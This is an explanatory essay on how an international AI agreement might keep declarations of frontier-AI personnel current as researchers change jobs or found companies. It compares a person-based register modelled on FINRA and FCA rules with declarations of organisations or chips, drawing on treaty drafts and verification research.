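# Keeping Declarations of AI Personnel Up to Date When Staff Change Jobs and Found Companies

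## What a personnel declaration is and how it goes out of date

A personnel declaration is a list of people working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A state gives the list to the other parties to an international agreement, or to a body that the agreement sets up. No such declaration exists yet. The idea comes from researchers who have drafted agreements to limit or halt the development of more powerful systems, and who had to work out how governments that distrust one another could check each other's compliance.

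Arms control has long used declarations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties provided inventories of their capital ships and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. But a declaration is only a state's own account of itself. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections and relies on self-reporting. The Soviet Union, they recount, ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. A list of personnel is therefore useful only to the extent that someone can check it.

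### Why an agreement might need names

Most plans for verifying AI agreements begin with computer chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to hide in large numbers. But AI also improves through better algorithms, and researchers can test many new ideas on modest equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Few people have the skills to do this work, so they are a second thing to track.

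With a list of personnel, the verifying body (the international body or other state that receives and checks declarations) knows whom to interview. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has a comparable power. Agreements known as Additional Protocols give it wide authority to interview people in states' nuclear programmes, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

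Inspectors have also worked from a list of names before. On 12 December 2002 Hans Blix, who led the UN commission inspecting Iraq, asked Baghdad for the personnel of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The list was to run from the top of each programme down to scientists and engineers, according to a UN spokesman cited in Dawn's *Iraq drafting requested list of scientists*. Iraq handed over more than 500 names on 28 December, according to an IAEA press statement (2002). Having the names was not enough to obtain testimony. By the time of the UN News report *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, the commission had requested private interviews with 13 Iraqis and held none, and two of the 13 had insisted on bringing a witness.

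Names also let an outsider check whether a declared team is as large as its government claims. OpenAI credited 470 contributors in its GPT-5 announcement. If a state declared a similarly ambitious project with a staff of 60, inspectors would want to know who was doing the rest of the work. Conversely, a company that claims only to run existing models for customers should not need several hundred researchers.

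The remaining use of a declaration is to help detect when people drop out of sight. Scher and Thiergart list tracking relevant personnel as one way to confirm that experts in AI and chips are not working on covert national projects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assigns a similar task to intelligence agencies, which would watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project. An agency can notice that specialists have vanished from a laboratory only if it knew they worked there. A declaration would provide that information openly, including to parties with weaker intelligence services. Checks on people are also quicker to set up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that personnel-based methods such as whistleblower programmes would offer some assurance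 with little preparation, whereas technical checks on chips still need research and new infrastructure.

### Updates and the two kinds of error

The first full list that a state files is its baseline declaration. An agreement can have the state report later changes against this baseline through periodic updates, event notifications or both. A periodic update is a full new list filed at fixed intervals, such as every quarter. An event notification reports a single change, such as a hire or a departure, within a set number of days. Security Council Resolution 1441 used a similar combination for Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the text published by the Acronym Institute, Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration, in addition to the twice-yearly declarations it already owed.

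Suppose a state files a baseline on 1 January for a project with ten staff, and every entry is right. Three ordinary changes then happen before the end of March.

| Date | What happens | People at the project | Names on the list | Stale entries | Missing entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The state files its baseline | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 January | An engineer leaves to found a company | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
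| 10 February | Two researchers join | 11 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 March | A researcher leaves for a post in a ministry | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A stale entry is a person still listed at a project they have left, and a missing entry is a person who works on the project but is not yet listed. By the end of March this list has two of each. It still has ten names for ten people, so an inspector who only counted them would find nothing wrong.

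With a quarterly update on 1 April, the engineer's entry stays wrong for 71 days and the two newcomers go unlisted for 50. If the agreement instead required a notification within 14 days of each change, and the state filed on time, no error would last longer than 14 days. However, the state would have to send four separate notices instead of one new list. Notifications would also record short stays that quarterly lists miss, for example if one of February's recruits had left before April.

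Neither method records where the engineer went unless the form includes that question. If the new company is also a covered project (an organisation or programme whose staff the state must declare), a single resignation results in an outdated entry at the old employer and a missing entry at the new one.

A missing entry keeps a person from being interviewed and makes a team look smaller than it is. A stale entry makes a person who has moved seem accounted for, so a government could transfer half of a declared team to a secret site and leave the list unchanged. Most errors of both kinds would presumably come from slow paperwork. But at least until the reporting deadline passes, the declaration looks the same whether the personnel office is slow or the government is concealing a transfer. A longer deadline therefore gives a government more time to pass off a concealed transfer as a clerical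 delay.

### Article IX in two drafts

Two related treaty drafts provide for the monitoring of researchers, each in its Article IX, and neither article sets such a deadline.

The earlier text accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters say they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustrative example. Under Article IX of this draft, an international agency would develop ways to verify a ban on certain research. These could include interviews, auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of researchers' "employment status and whereabouts".

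Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their version in November 2025. It gives the leading role to the United States and China, whose officials would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. A researcher's home state could oversee an interview to guard against misconduct. The version keeps the monitoring of employment status but drops "whereabouts".

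The notes to the article do not explain the deletion. The likely reason is a wish to limit intrusion, since non-invasive measures are a stated aim elsewhere. But the deletion loses information, because an employer's name can stay correct while the person spends six months at another site or in another country. Employment status would show that the engineer in the example above had resigned, but not that a company had quietly lent a researcher to a military laboratory.

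Both drafts would monitor people who previously worked on restricted topics as well as people now working in adjacent areas. If states turned the article into a list, a researcher who left the field would therefore remain a covered person, someone the agreement requires a state to declare. Names would rarely come off the list, so it would grow with every new cohort, and the entries for people's current employers would go out of date. The MIRI authors cite a precedent for monitoring employment in this way, a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

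The length of the list depends just as much on what counts as "restricted". The book draft's *Article VIII* counts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, training methods suited to consumer hardware, research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and advances in AI chips. The MIRI version is narrower on software. It restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it leaves alone work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. It still restricts the design of better AI chips, so a literal reading of its Article IX already covers chip designers, but the accompanying notes make monitoring semiconductor engineers optional, for states willing to bear the cost. Negotiators would have to settle whether chip designers are covered before anyone could compile a baseline.

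Neither Article IX requires a state to hand over a list. Under each, verification mechanisms "could include" monitoring, and a domestic agency must maintain awareness of, and relationships with, researchers in adjacent areas. An agency that did this properly would end up with something like a register. In his 2026 paper, Scher goes further and expects that an agreement would require high-risk organisations and individuals to declare themselves to the verification authorities. Self-declaration could help keep records current, because the employer and the employee know about a move before any ministry does.

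The MIRI draft sets exact deadlines for chips but none for personnel. Each state must submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before it transfers any AI chips. For people, the draft sets no first filing date, update interval or notice period. It leaves the design of the mechanisms to a technical division, which could add those numbers later. Until it did, even the whistleblower clause would be hard to apply to personnel. Both the MIRI draft and the book draft's *Article X* protect people who report the falsification of declarations, but without a due date it is difficult to say when an outdated entry becomes a false one.

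None of this is close to adoption. MIRI says in the *Summary* of its draft that it does not expect governments to go straight to such an agreement. It sketches a first stage in which the United States and China begin to track AI hardware and research at home.

### How many people would be on the list

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 technical staff. They first counted the contributors named in developers' own publications: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for a total of 2,708. They then rounded up generously because Anthropic, xAI and others do not publish enough detail to count.

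Nearly half of the 5,000 is therefore an allowance for companies nobody could count. The rest comes from contributor lists, which record who worked on a model at some point, not who is employed on a given day. The six publications span 2024 and 2025, so anyone who changed companies in between may appear twice. The figure is good enough to show that the list would run to thousands of names, not millions, but it could not be used to check a particular state's declaration.

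The paper also reports a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Its evidence is one interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget at "sub-150". A treaty could hardly use an executive's judgement about talent to define a covered person, though a verifying body might well use such judgements to decide whom to interview first.

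Wider definitions produce much longer lists. Attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, though the authors think only a few thousand of them may be crucial. People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter.

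The workload depends on which of these numbers is used. If departures each year equalled 10 per cent of current headcount, a round figure for illustration rather than a measured rate, a list of 5,000 people would have 500 departures a year to record, and a list of 70,000 would have 7,000. New hires would also have to be reported.

There are three views on whether that upkeep is worth the trouble. The first is that states should register named people and report every move. The second is that states should declare organisations and let inspectors consult staff records when they need to. The third is that states should rely mainly on chips, so that staff moves matter less, and use information about people as a supplement.

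## The case for a register of named people updated at every move

The case for registering AI researchers by name depends on there being few enough of them to track. Scher and colleagues write that the world may have so few top AI researchers that states could track "a significant fraction of them", though they don't claim that anyone could track them all. If about 5,000 people do the technical work at the leading companies, a register of them would be shorter than the staff list of many hospitals.

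The same authors expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large secret projects, which need many researchers and many chips. They are less confident about small ones. A team pursuing an alternative to today's machine learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. It would have no data centre to photograph, so missing people might be the best sign of it.

Governments have long acted on the belief that know-how moves with people. Scher and colleagues recount that near the end of the Second World War, Britain and the United States ran the Alsos Mission to capture German nuclear scientists, partly to keep the Soviet Union from getting them. A secret American programme, Operation Paperclip, then hired German rocket engineers. AI companies recruit on the same principle. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes rival laboratories hiring from one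 small pool of researchers. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic.

A list organised by employer works badly when people change jobs or found companies. The old employer deletes an entry, the new one creates another if it has to file at all, and nothing connects the two. In a register organised by person, each person's record stays open and the employer on it is updated at each move.

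No published draft agreement describes such a register. The design below is therefore pieced together, largely from the rules of two financial regulators, and the MIRI authors have not endorsed any of its details.

### Two registers that already follow people

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American brokerage firms under federal law. Anyone who does securities business with the investing public must register with it. FINRA (2026) reported 639,723 registered representatives at 3,184 firms at the end of 2025. During the year, 46,795 people entered its membership and 41,570 left, not counting people who only moved between member firms. The register therefore handled about 88,000 arrivals and departures, nearly 18 times the MIRI authors' estimate of the whole group.

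Two forms keep FINRA's register up to date. Form U4 opens a person's registration. Under *Application for Registration*, a section of FINRA's by-laws, the form must stay current "at all times", and the filer has 30 days after learning of a change to amend it, or ten days if the change is an event that disqualifies the person by law from the industry. Form U5 closes the registration. FINRA's *Notification by Member to the Corporation and Associated Person of Termination* gives the firm 30 days after a departure to file the form, requires it to send the person a copy, and sets a late fee. If the firm later learns that the notice was wrong or incomplete, it has 30 days from then to correct it.

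In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps a public register of financial firms and individuals. It includes a Directory of staff such as certification employees, whose fitness the firms themselves assess. The FCA's *SUP 16.26 Reporting of information about Directory persons*, last amended on 24 April 2026, gives a firm 20 business days to report that someone has started work or that a detail has changed, and seven business days to report that someone has left. A firm that has reported nothing for a year must confirm that its entries are still correct.

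Until this year the limit was seven days for everything. According to the law firm TLT's *FCA finalises Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*, the FCA kept the shorter limit for departures because people who no longer work for a firm pose a higher risk of fraud and harm to consumers. A stale entry on a declaration of AI staff is dangerous for a comparable reason, since it presents someone as a current member of staff when they may have left. The rules for senior managers are looser. Mondaq's *Streamlining senior manager accountability* reports that firms now have up to six months to notify the FCA of changes to the documents that set out who is responsible for what.

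In the American system, a broker may not deal with the public before registering, so the hiring firm has its own reason to file Form U4 promptly. An AI register would lack this incentive because nobody needs a registration to write training code. A state could create a similar one by requiring the operators of large chip clusters to check for an active entry before giving a researcher an account. Otherwise, an AI register would work more like the FCA's Directory, where a certified employee can start work before the firm reports it.

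### What the register would record

Each covered person would receive a permanent number that nobody else ever gets. Names are less reliable identifiers, especially across languages. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, is about a researcher whom English-language reports call Lilian Weng. Software that compared the two spellings would treat them as two people. The FCA collects dates of birth and passport or National Insurance numbers to distinguish people with similar names, and keeps these details out of the public Directory. A verifying body could likewise hold the identity documents itself and use only the number in everyday work.

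Giving each person a number also prevents double counting. FINRA's member firms had 653,877 registrations at the end of 2025, about 14,000 more than the number of registered people, because some representatives register with several firms. If a state added up AI companies' lists, it would likewise count twice any researcher who consults for two laboratories.

Seven kinds of event would require a notice.

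| Event | Who files | Effect on the record | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | New employer and the person | Opens an entry at the new project | 7 days |
| Departure | Old employer and the person | Closes the entry and gives the next employer, if known | 7 days |
| Founding a company | The founder, then the company | Opens an entry before the company has a personnel office | 7 days |
| Secondment | Lender and host | Adds a second workplace and leaves the employer unchanged | 7 days |
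| Contract work | The client project and the contractor | Adds a project | 7 days |
| Change of role | Employer | Updates the type of work | 30 days |
| Leave of more than 30 days | Employer | Marks the person as absent, without the reason | 30 days |

Secondments and contracts are on the list because a person can change projects without changing employer. Long leave is on it because colleagues or foreign analysts may notice that someone has stopped coming to work, and a record of ordinary leave gives them an innocent explanation that inspectors can check.

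Every notice would carry the person's number, the employer, the place of work, a broad category of work, the date of the event and the date of filing. The FCA lets a firm leave out a workplace if publishing it would put someone at risk. An AI register would always need the workplace, since one of its purposes is to show movement between sites, but the verifying body could keep that field confidential.

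One field on Form U5, the reason for leaving, is better left out of the register. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over Barret Zoph's move from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI in January. Mira Murati, who runs the start-up, reportedly told staff that it had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo of OpenAI said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks" and told her staff that OpenAI did not share those concerns. A regulator that protects investors has to look into such a dispute, but a verifying body needs to know only what both companies agreed on, that Zoph had left one and was joining the other.

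Companies and individuals would file with a national authority, which would pass each notice to the verifying body. The state would remain answerable for the result because it signs the agreement. Anyone who found a mistake would have seven days to correct it, and the earlier version would stay visible with the date of the change so that a company could not alter its record unnoticed. The person named in a notice would get a copy and could dispute it. Employers would pay a fee for late notices, as in finance, and deliberately false notices would need much heavier penalties. Each employer would confirm its full list once a year.

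### Why both employers file

FINRA already matches departures with arrivals, though only to compile statistics. Its *Industry Snapshot* counts a transfer when someone drops a registration at one firm and adds one at another between 15 days before and 60 days after dropping the first. A verifying body could run a similar comparison daily on an AI register.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a researcher has left, and after 30 days no other project has reported hiring them. The software flags the record, and the national authority asks the researcher what they are doing now. Most answers would be ordinary, such as a long holiday, a doctorate or a job at a bank. The authority doesn't need to suspect anything before it asks, so the researcher need not take the question as an accusation. If a project reports a hire but no departure has been reported, the authority asks the old employer. This can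 reveal within days an outdated entry that might otherwise have lasted until the next full list. If the reported dates conflict, the authority asks both companies.

Both the old and the new employer need to report each move so that the authority can check one report against the other. If only hiring companies reported, a researcher who left for a secret project would stay on the old laboratory's list indefinitely. If only the old employer reported, the authority would know that people had left but would have no independent record of where they went.

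Matching the two employers' notices can fail when one government controls both employers. A state that wanted to move thirty researchers to a hidden site could tell their laboratory to report no departures, and the software would have nothing to flag. The laboratory would then have to keep listing thirty people who were absent from its offices. Inspectors could ask to interview any of them, and their former colleagues would know they had gone. Matching therefore catches carelessness and concealment by a single company, while a state that conceals moves on purpose has to tell a lie that other methods can test. Matching works best when someone moves between rival countries, because neither government controls both notices.

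### One researcher's moves, 2024 to 2026

Lilian Weng's recent career shows what the register would have required if it had existed since the start of 2024 and covered both of her employers. According to Huxiu, Weng joined OpenAI in about 2018 and became its vice president of research and safety in August 2024. Coinlive, citing TechCrunch, reported that her last day was 15 November 2024 and that she did not disclose her plans. Thinking Machines Lab launched publicly in February 2025 with Weng as one of six co-founders.

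On 27 July 2026 she published a note to colleagues explaining that her health could no longer sustain the workload. Her last working day was 28 July. On 29 July OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back to lead a team whose work includes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* (2026) dates the resignation to 28 July instead of 27 July, which is a good reason to count from the last working day rather than an announcement. By mid-August, Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) said she had rejoined. That coverage does not give her first day at OpenAI, so the table uses 29 July, the earliest plausible date, as an assumption.

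| Date | Event | Notices due | Last day to file | How long the register could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Promotion at OpenAI | OpenAI: change of role | 30 days after the promotion | 30 days, for the role only |
| 15 November 2024 | Last day at OpenAI | OpenAI and Weng: departure | 22 November 2024 | 7 days |
| Between November 2024 and February 2025 | Starts work on Thinking Machines | Weng: founding; the company: hire | 7 days after she started | 7 days |
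| 28 July 2026 | Last day at Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines and Weng: departure | 4 August 2026 | 7 days |
| 29 July 2026 at the earliest | Returns to OpenAI | OpenAI and Weng: hire | 5 August 2026 | 7 days |

That makes nine notices in two years, four of them from Weng. She also took sick leave during the rush to release Inkling, her company's first open-weight model, but this would have needed a notice only if it had lasted more than 30 days. She considered a narrower role as well, which would have needed no notice because she turned it down.

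In the summer of 2026 the register would have contained an error for at most eight days, from 28 July to 5 August. Under the FCA's deadlines, Thinking Machines would have had until 6 August to report that Weng had left, and OpenAI until 26 August to report that she had arrived. If each had filed on its last permitted day, Weng would have appeared to work nowhere for 20 days while she was at OpenAI. A register used to find unmatched departures would wrongly flag many people if it allowed more time to report hires than departures, so the design allows seven days for both.

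The winter of 2024 is the more interesting test. Between 78 and 105 days passed from Weng's last day at OpenAI to the public debut of Thinking Machines, depending on the day in February. With no new employer on file by 15 December, the authority would have asked what she was doing. If she had already begun work on the start-up, an honest answer would have revealed it at least 48 days before its debut. (Whether so young a company should count as a covered project is a separate problem.)

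One of her co-founders, John Schulman, moved faster. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* recounts, and was at Thinking Machines by February 2025. A list filed every July would have shown him at OpenAI and then at Thinking Machines, but never at Anthropic. Thinking Machines' own list would also have gone out of date quickly. The Next Web reports that 13 of the company's 42 founding members had left by May 2026.

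### Late and false filings

The financial registers show that regulators can run a system of notices for hundreds of thousands of people, but they offer much less evidence that the entries are accurate. Under its rules, the FCA will not verify what firms report about people in the Directory. According to a disciplinary decision quoted in Robert D. Mitchell's *False U5 filings*, an article from an American law firm, FINRA cannot investigate every detail and has to depend on its members to report accurately. FINRA's annual statistics count arrivals and departures but not late or corrected forms, so they give no error rate that designers of an AI register could use.

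BrokeAndBroker, a site that follows the brokerage industry, describes a settlement in which FINRA alleged that a firm had failed to update its staff's forms within 30 days. Twenty-two of those staff had already reported the events in question, such as outside business or bankruptcy, on the firm's own annual questionnaire, but the firm apparently failed to pass the information on in time. This is one case and only an allegation, but it is a reason to let researchers file directly with the authority instead of relying on a personnel office to do it.

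Double filing would also make lateness easier to detect. FINRA can charge a late fee once a form arrives, but a departure that nobody reports may go unnoticed for some time. In the AI register, the authority could see from the new employer's notice that the old employer's was missing, and could use the date of hire to estimate roughly how late it was. Employers would still file late, but the authority would know which ones, and after a year or two it could tell a disorganised company from one whose missing notices all concerned the same research group.

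Some errors would arise even when nobody changed jobs. When the FCA changed its role categories in July 2026, some people had duplicate entries, and BVRLA's *FCA confirms SMCR certification regime update* warned that these might stay visible from 10 to 30 July. The FCA said it would remove them itself. The MIRI draft lets a technical body redefine restricted research as the field changes, and each new definition could make thousands of entries wrong at once. The verifying body would have to announce such changes in advance and exempt employers from late fees while they updated their entries.

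### Would rivals use it to recruit?

A register that sorts companies' researchers by type of work would do little to help competitors poach the well-known ones, though companies might object to it on those grounds. Laboratories already publish the names of hundreds of contributors to their models, and the press reported Weng's return to OpenAI within a day of her leaving Thinking Machines. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which found them without a register. The FCA considers it a benefit of its public Directory that firms can look people up before hiring them.

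The objection is stronger for less prominent staff and for the details of their work. Apple is suing OpenAI, which it accuses of using internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If recruiters do this, a register that listed project names would help them considerably. With broad categories such as "training methods" or "chip design", an inspector could still choose whom to interview, but a recruiter would have much less to work with.

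Keeping the names from other companies is fairly easy, since only the national authority and the verifying body need to see them. Keeping them from rival governments is harder, and an intelligence service may want to recruit researchers as sources rather than employees. The verifying body could show other states only code numbers and totals, and release a name when someone requests an interview. But Article X of the MIRI draft requires the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including declarations, without filtering, so that each can check the other for itself. Hiding the names would require an exception, and Washington and Beijing would then have to trust the verifying body to match the notices correctly.

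## The case for declaring organisations or chips instead of people

A state that declared organisations instead of people would have far less to hide from rival governments. It would report which companies, laboratories and ministries run covered projects, where those projects are and how many people work on them. Inspectors would ask for names when they needed them.

The main attraction is having less to update. By FINRA's figures, brokerage firms have on average about 200 registered representatives each, so a list of firms is about 200 times shorter than a list of people. Under the register described above, Lilian Weng's moves between 2024 and 2026 would have required nine notices. A declaration of organisations would have required one, when Thinking Machines Lab started work, plus small corrections to the headcounts there and at OpenAI.

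### Duties that AI law places on companies

AI law already works this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will meet it. The Commission keeps a public list of these models up to date. New York's RAISE Act requires the developers it covers to register with the state and renew periodically. Illinois's SB 315 uses a revenue threshold to decide which developers it covers, but this can miss a young company with many researchers and few customers.

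The European notice is an event notification and the New York renewal is a periodic update. Both cover a company or its model, so a researcher's resignation triggers neither.

These laws do assume that the regulator and the government are on the same side. MIRI, in its summary of Scher and Thiergart's paper, observes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. Under an international agreement, the government that forwards a company's declaration may be the one hiding the project, so someone from outside has to check. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting AI developers through interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. Inspectors with those powers could read a company's payroll on site, so the state would not need to send a copy abroad.

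The saving would be greatest in chipmaking. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Watching TSMC and its main suppliers would almost certainly cost less than following each of the industry's million or so employees.

### Names on request

This approach depends on how quickly inspectors can get names and whether they can trust the names they get. Iraq took 16 days to answer Hans Blix's request for names in December 2002. A company with a working payroll system could answer the same afternoon. A government with something to hide would prefer to take 16 days, because that is enough time to remove people from the records and tell their colleagues what to say.

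Cryptography offers a partial remedy. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues describe commitments, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file would produce a different string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. They discuss commitments for AI models and the locations of sensitive facilities, but the method would also suit staff records. Every Friday a company would add some random characters to its current staff file, so that outsiders could not guess the contents, then calculate a string from the file and send only the string to the verifying body. If inspectors later asked who worked there in the first week of March, the company would hand over that week's file and the inspectors would recalculate the string. If anyone had deleted a researcher from the file after the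 string was sent, the new string would not match the original.

A commitment proves that nobody has altered the file since, but the file could have been false from the start. Harack and colleagues warn that a lie may survive for a long time if nobody opens the committed information, and recommend opening some of it, selected at random or by the other side. This would make the proposal quite similar to a register. The company would have to keep an accurate list every week, and the main difference is that the names would stay on its premises until an inspector asked for them.

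A headcount without supporting staff files would miss many staff moves. In the earlier example of a project with ten staff, the count would have been correct on both 1 January and 1 April but shown none of the four moves. Inspectors could find the two leavers by comparing old staff files with new ones, but they would need a reason to ask. A register that matches departures with arrivals would automatically give them that reason.

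### Counting chips

Others would make computing hardware the main object of verification and treat people as a supplement. MIRI's summary begins with ways to track chips, and mentions whistleblower programmes and interviews with insiders only near the end, as additional help. Chips are hard to hide in large numbers and, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. In one model that the Board considers promising, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable system, and the data centre operator would check for that notification before granting access, without needing to know who wrote the training code.

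Chips also have a known total. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a finite resource a state can account for, the less it can be using in secret. If inspectors know that a country has a million advanced chips and can establish how 950,000 of them are being used, a hidden project can have at most 50,000 chips from the known stock. People have no equivalent total, so inspectors who confirmed the whereabouts of 4,500 declared researchers would learn nothing about how many undeclared ones there were.

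A secret chip factory would make this calculation inaccurate. Harack and colleagues accept this, but argue that the money and skilled labour a country puts into its known factories can't also go into hidden ones, so analysts could still estimate roughly how much might be missing.

### Why Harack and colleagues doubt personnel checks

In a footnote, Harack and colleagues call monitoring relevant people "likely infeasible". Two appendices to their study give most of the reasoning.

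The case for declaring organisations or chips starts from the fact that a state can show inspectors a team, its offices and its work, but can hardly show that no other team exists. Promises about how the state manages its staff are hard to verify for the same reason. It might show inspectors its recruitment procedures, background checks and travel rules, but it has no way of proving that it doesn't also put pressure on the same people in private through loyalty tests or threats. Harack and colleagues consider having AI systems watch key staff continuously. These systems would be a tempting target for spies, and inspectors would still not know whether the people being watched were the only ones able to break the agreement.

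Interviews depend on finding someone who knows about a violation and is willing to talk. A government can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep them away from inspectors.

They also sketch a demanding whistleblower scheme. Staff whose jobs guarantee they would know about particular violations would travel regularly and separately to a secure neutral building. To protect other secrets, each might give only a single yes-or-no signal, and the operators would combine many signals before either side saw the result. A government could still hide the violation from those staff or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower schemes can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

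This is a strong argument against treating any list as complete, but a weaker one against having a list. Harack and colleagues themselves advise states to build agreements around declarations, because an inspector then needs to find only a discrepancy. A missing entry would count as a discrepancy, at least once the reporting deadline had passed.

They also write that governing algorithms would require controls on personnel. Much of their study concerns rules about what happens inside data centres, where a state can check chips instead if checks on people fail. The two treaty drafts discussed earlier restrict research itself, so a state that signed either would need some way to check on researchers, even an unreliable one.

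Harack and colleagues warn that even a person's place of work may be sensitive for national security if the person is important enough. This is the strongest objection in their analysis to the register, which must record workplaces and, under the MIRI draft, would show them to both the US and Chinese governments. A declaration of organisations would reveal the sites but not who worked at each.

### How much the other personnel checks need a list

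Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give people a much larger role. They identify six largely independent "layers" for checking compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three, the personnel layers, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. But they say it is unclear how effective any of the personnel layers would be. For whistleblowers and interviews, they give much the same reason as Harack and colleagues, which is that accomplices may be loyal and can lie.

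They are more optimistic partly because the projects they have in mind are large, using thousands of advanced chips for months. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 people on the first Gemini models. To hide a violation, a government would have to silence everyone who noticed it. If it also wanted to falsify readings from the devices monitoring its chips, it would need engineers to do the tampering, and any of them could talk.

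Adding a weak check to a strong one can still help. Harack and colleagues calculate that if a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, independent check, the chance of getting past both is 1 per cent (0.2 × 0.05). Even if a cheat could get past interviews 80 per cent of the time, adding them to the stronger check would reduce the chance of success from 5 to 4 per cent. However, the multiplication is valid only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons, and a small team of loyal experts might be able to defeat both.

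None of the three personnel layers requires a register that tracks every career move. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues outline, an employer would regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the verifying body, so that nobody could tell which visitor had reported something. Companies such as TSMC and Amazon Web Services have around 100,000 employees each, which makes sending everyone impractical, so the employer would send a selection. The verifying body would check that selection against publications and social media, test whether visitors knew what their jobs required, and consider whether the number of staff was normal for the work. If the employer sent impostors, one of them might report the deception.

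Inspectors need correct names on the day they choose whom to interview, and staff files could supply those names. Intelligence agencies can work without the other government's help, although an accurate list would save them effort.

A list of AI researchers would also leave out many useful witnesses. Baker and colleagues name construction and maintenance workers, chip suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff among those who might know about a hidden data centre. A register of all these people would be enormous. Naming individuals is more practical for a small specialism. A government trying to defeat monitoring of its chips would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifying body could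 keep a list of that length current with a few clerks.

### Interviews from an incomplete list

Defenders of a register can reply that interviews can work even when the register contains a good deal of clerical error. Suppose a project has 287 staff, the number of contributors to GPT-4, and 20 of them know about a violation. If inspectors interview 30 people chosen at random from a complete list, they have about a 90 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. If slow paperwork has left a random tenth of the staff off the list, about 18 of the 20 are among the 258 remaining names, and the chance is still about 90 per cent.

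If the government has deliberately left off the 20 who know, however, inspectors could interview everyone on the list and meet none of them. Even if the 20 are listed and inspectors meet one, that person may lie.

If the list is used only for interviews, one that is a few weeks out of date is nearly as good as a current one, provided the errors are accidental. Weekly commitments would make it somewhat harder for a company to pass off deliberate omissions as accidents, because it would have to commit to a staff list before it knew when inspectors would come.

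### What chip counts miss

Defenders of a register have a stronger reply to the chip view, because some important research needs very few chips. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Their draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If the trend continued, a developer could match what 16 chips do today with about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. To keep the same level of control, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

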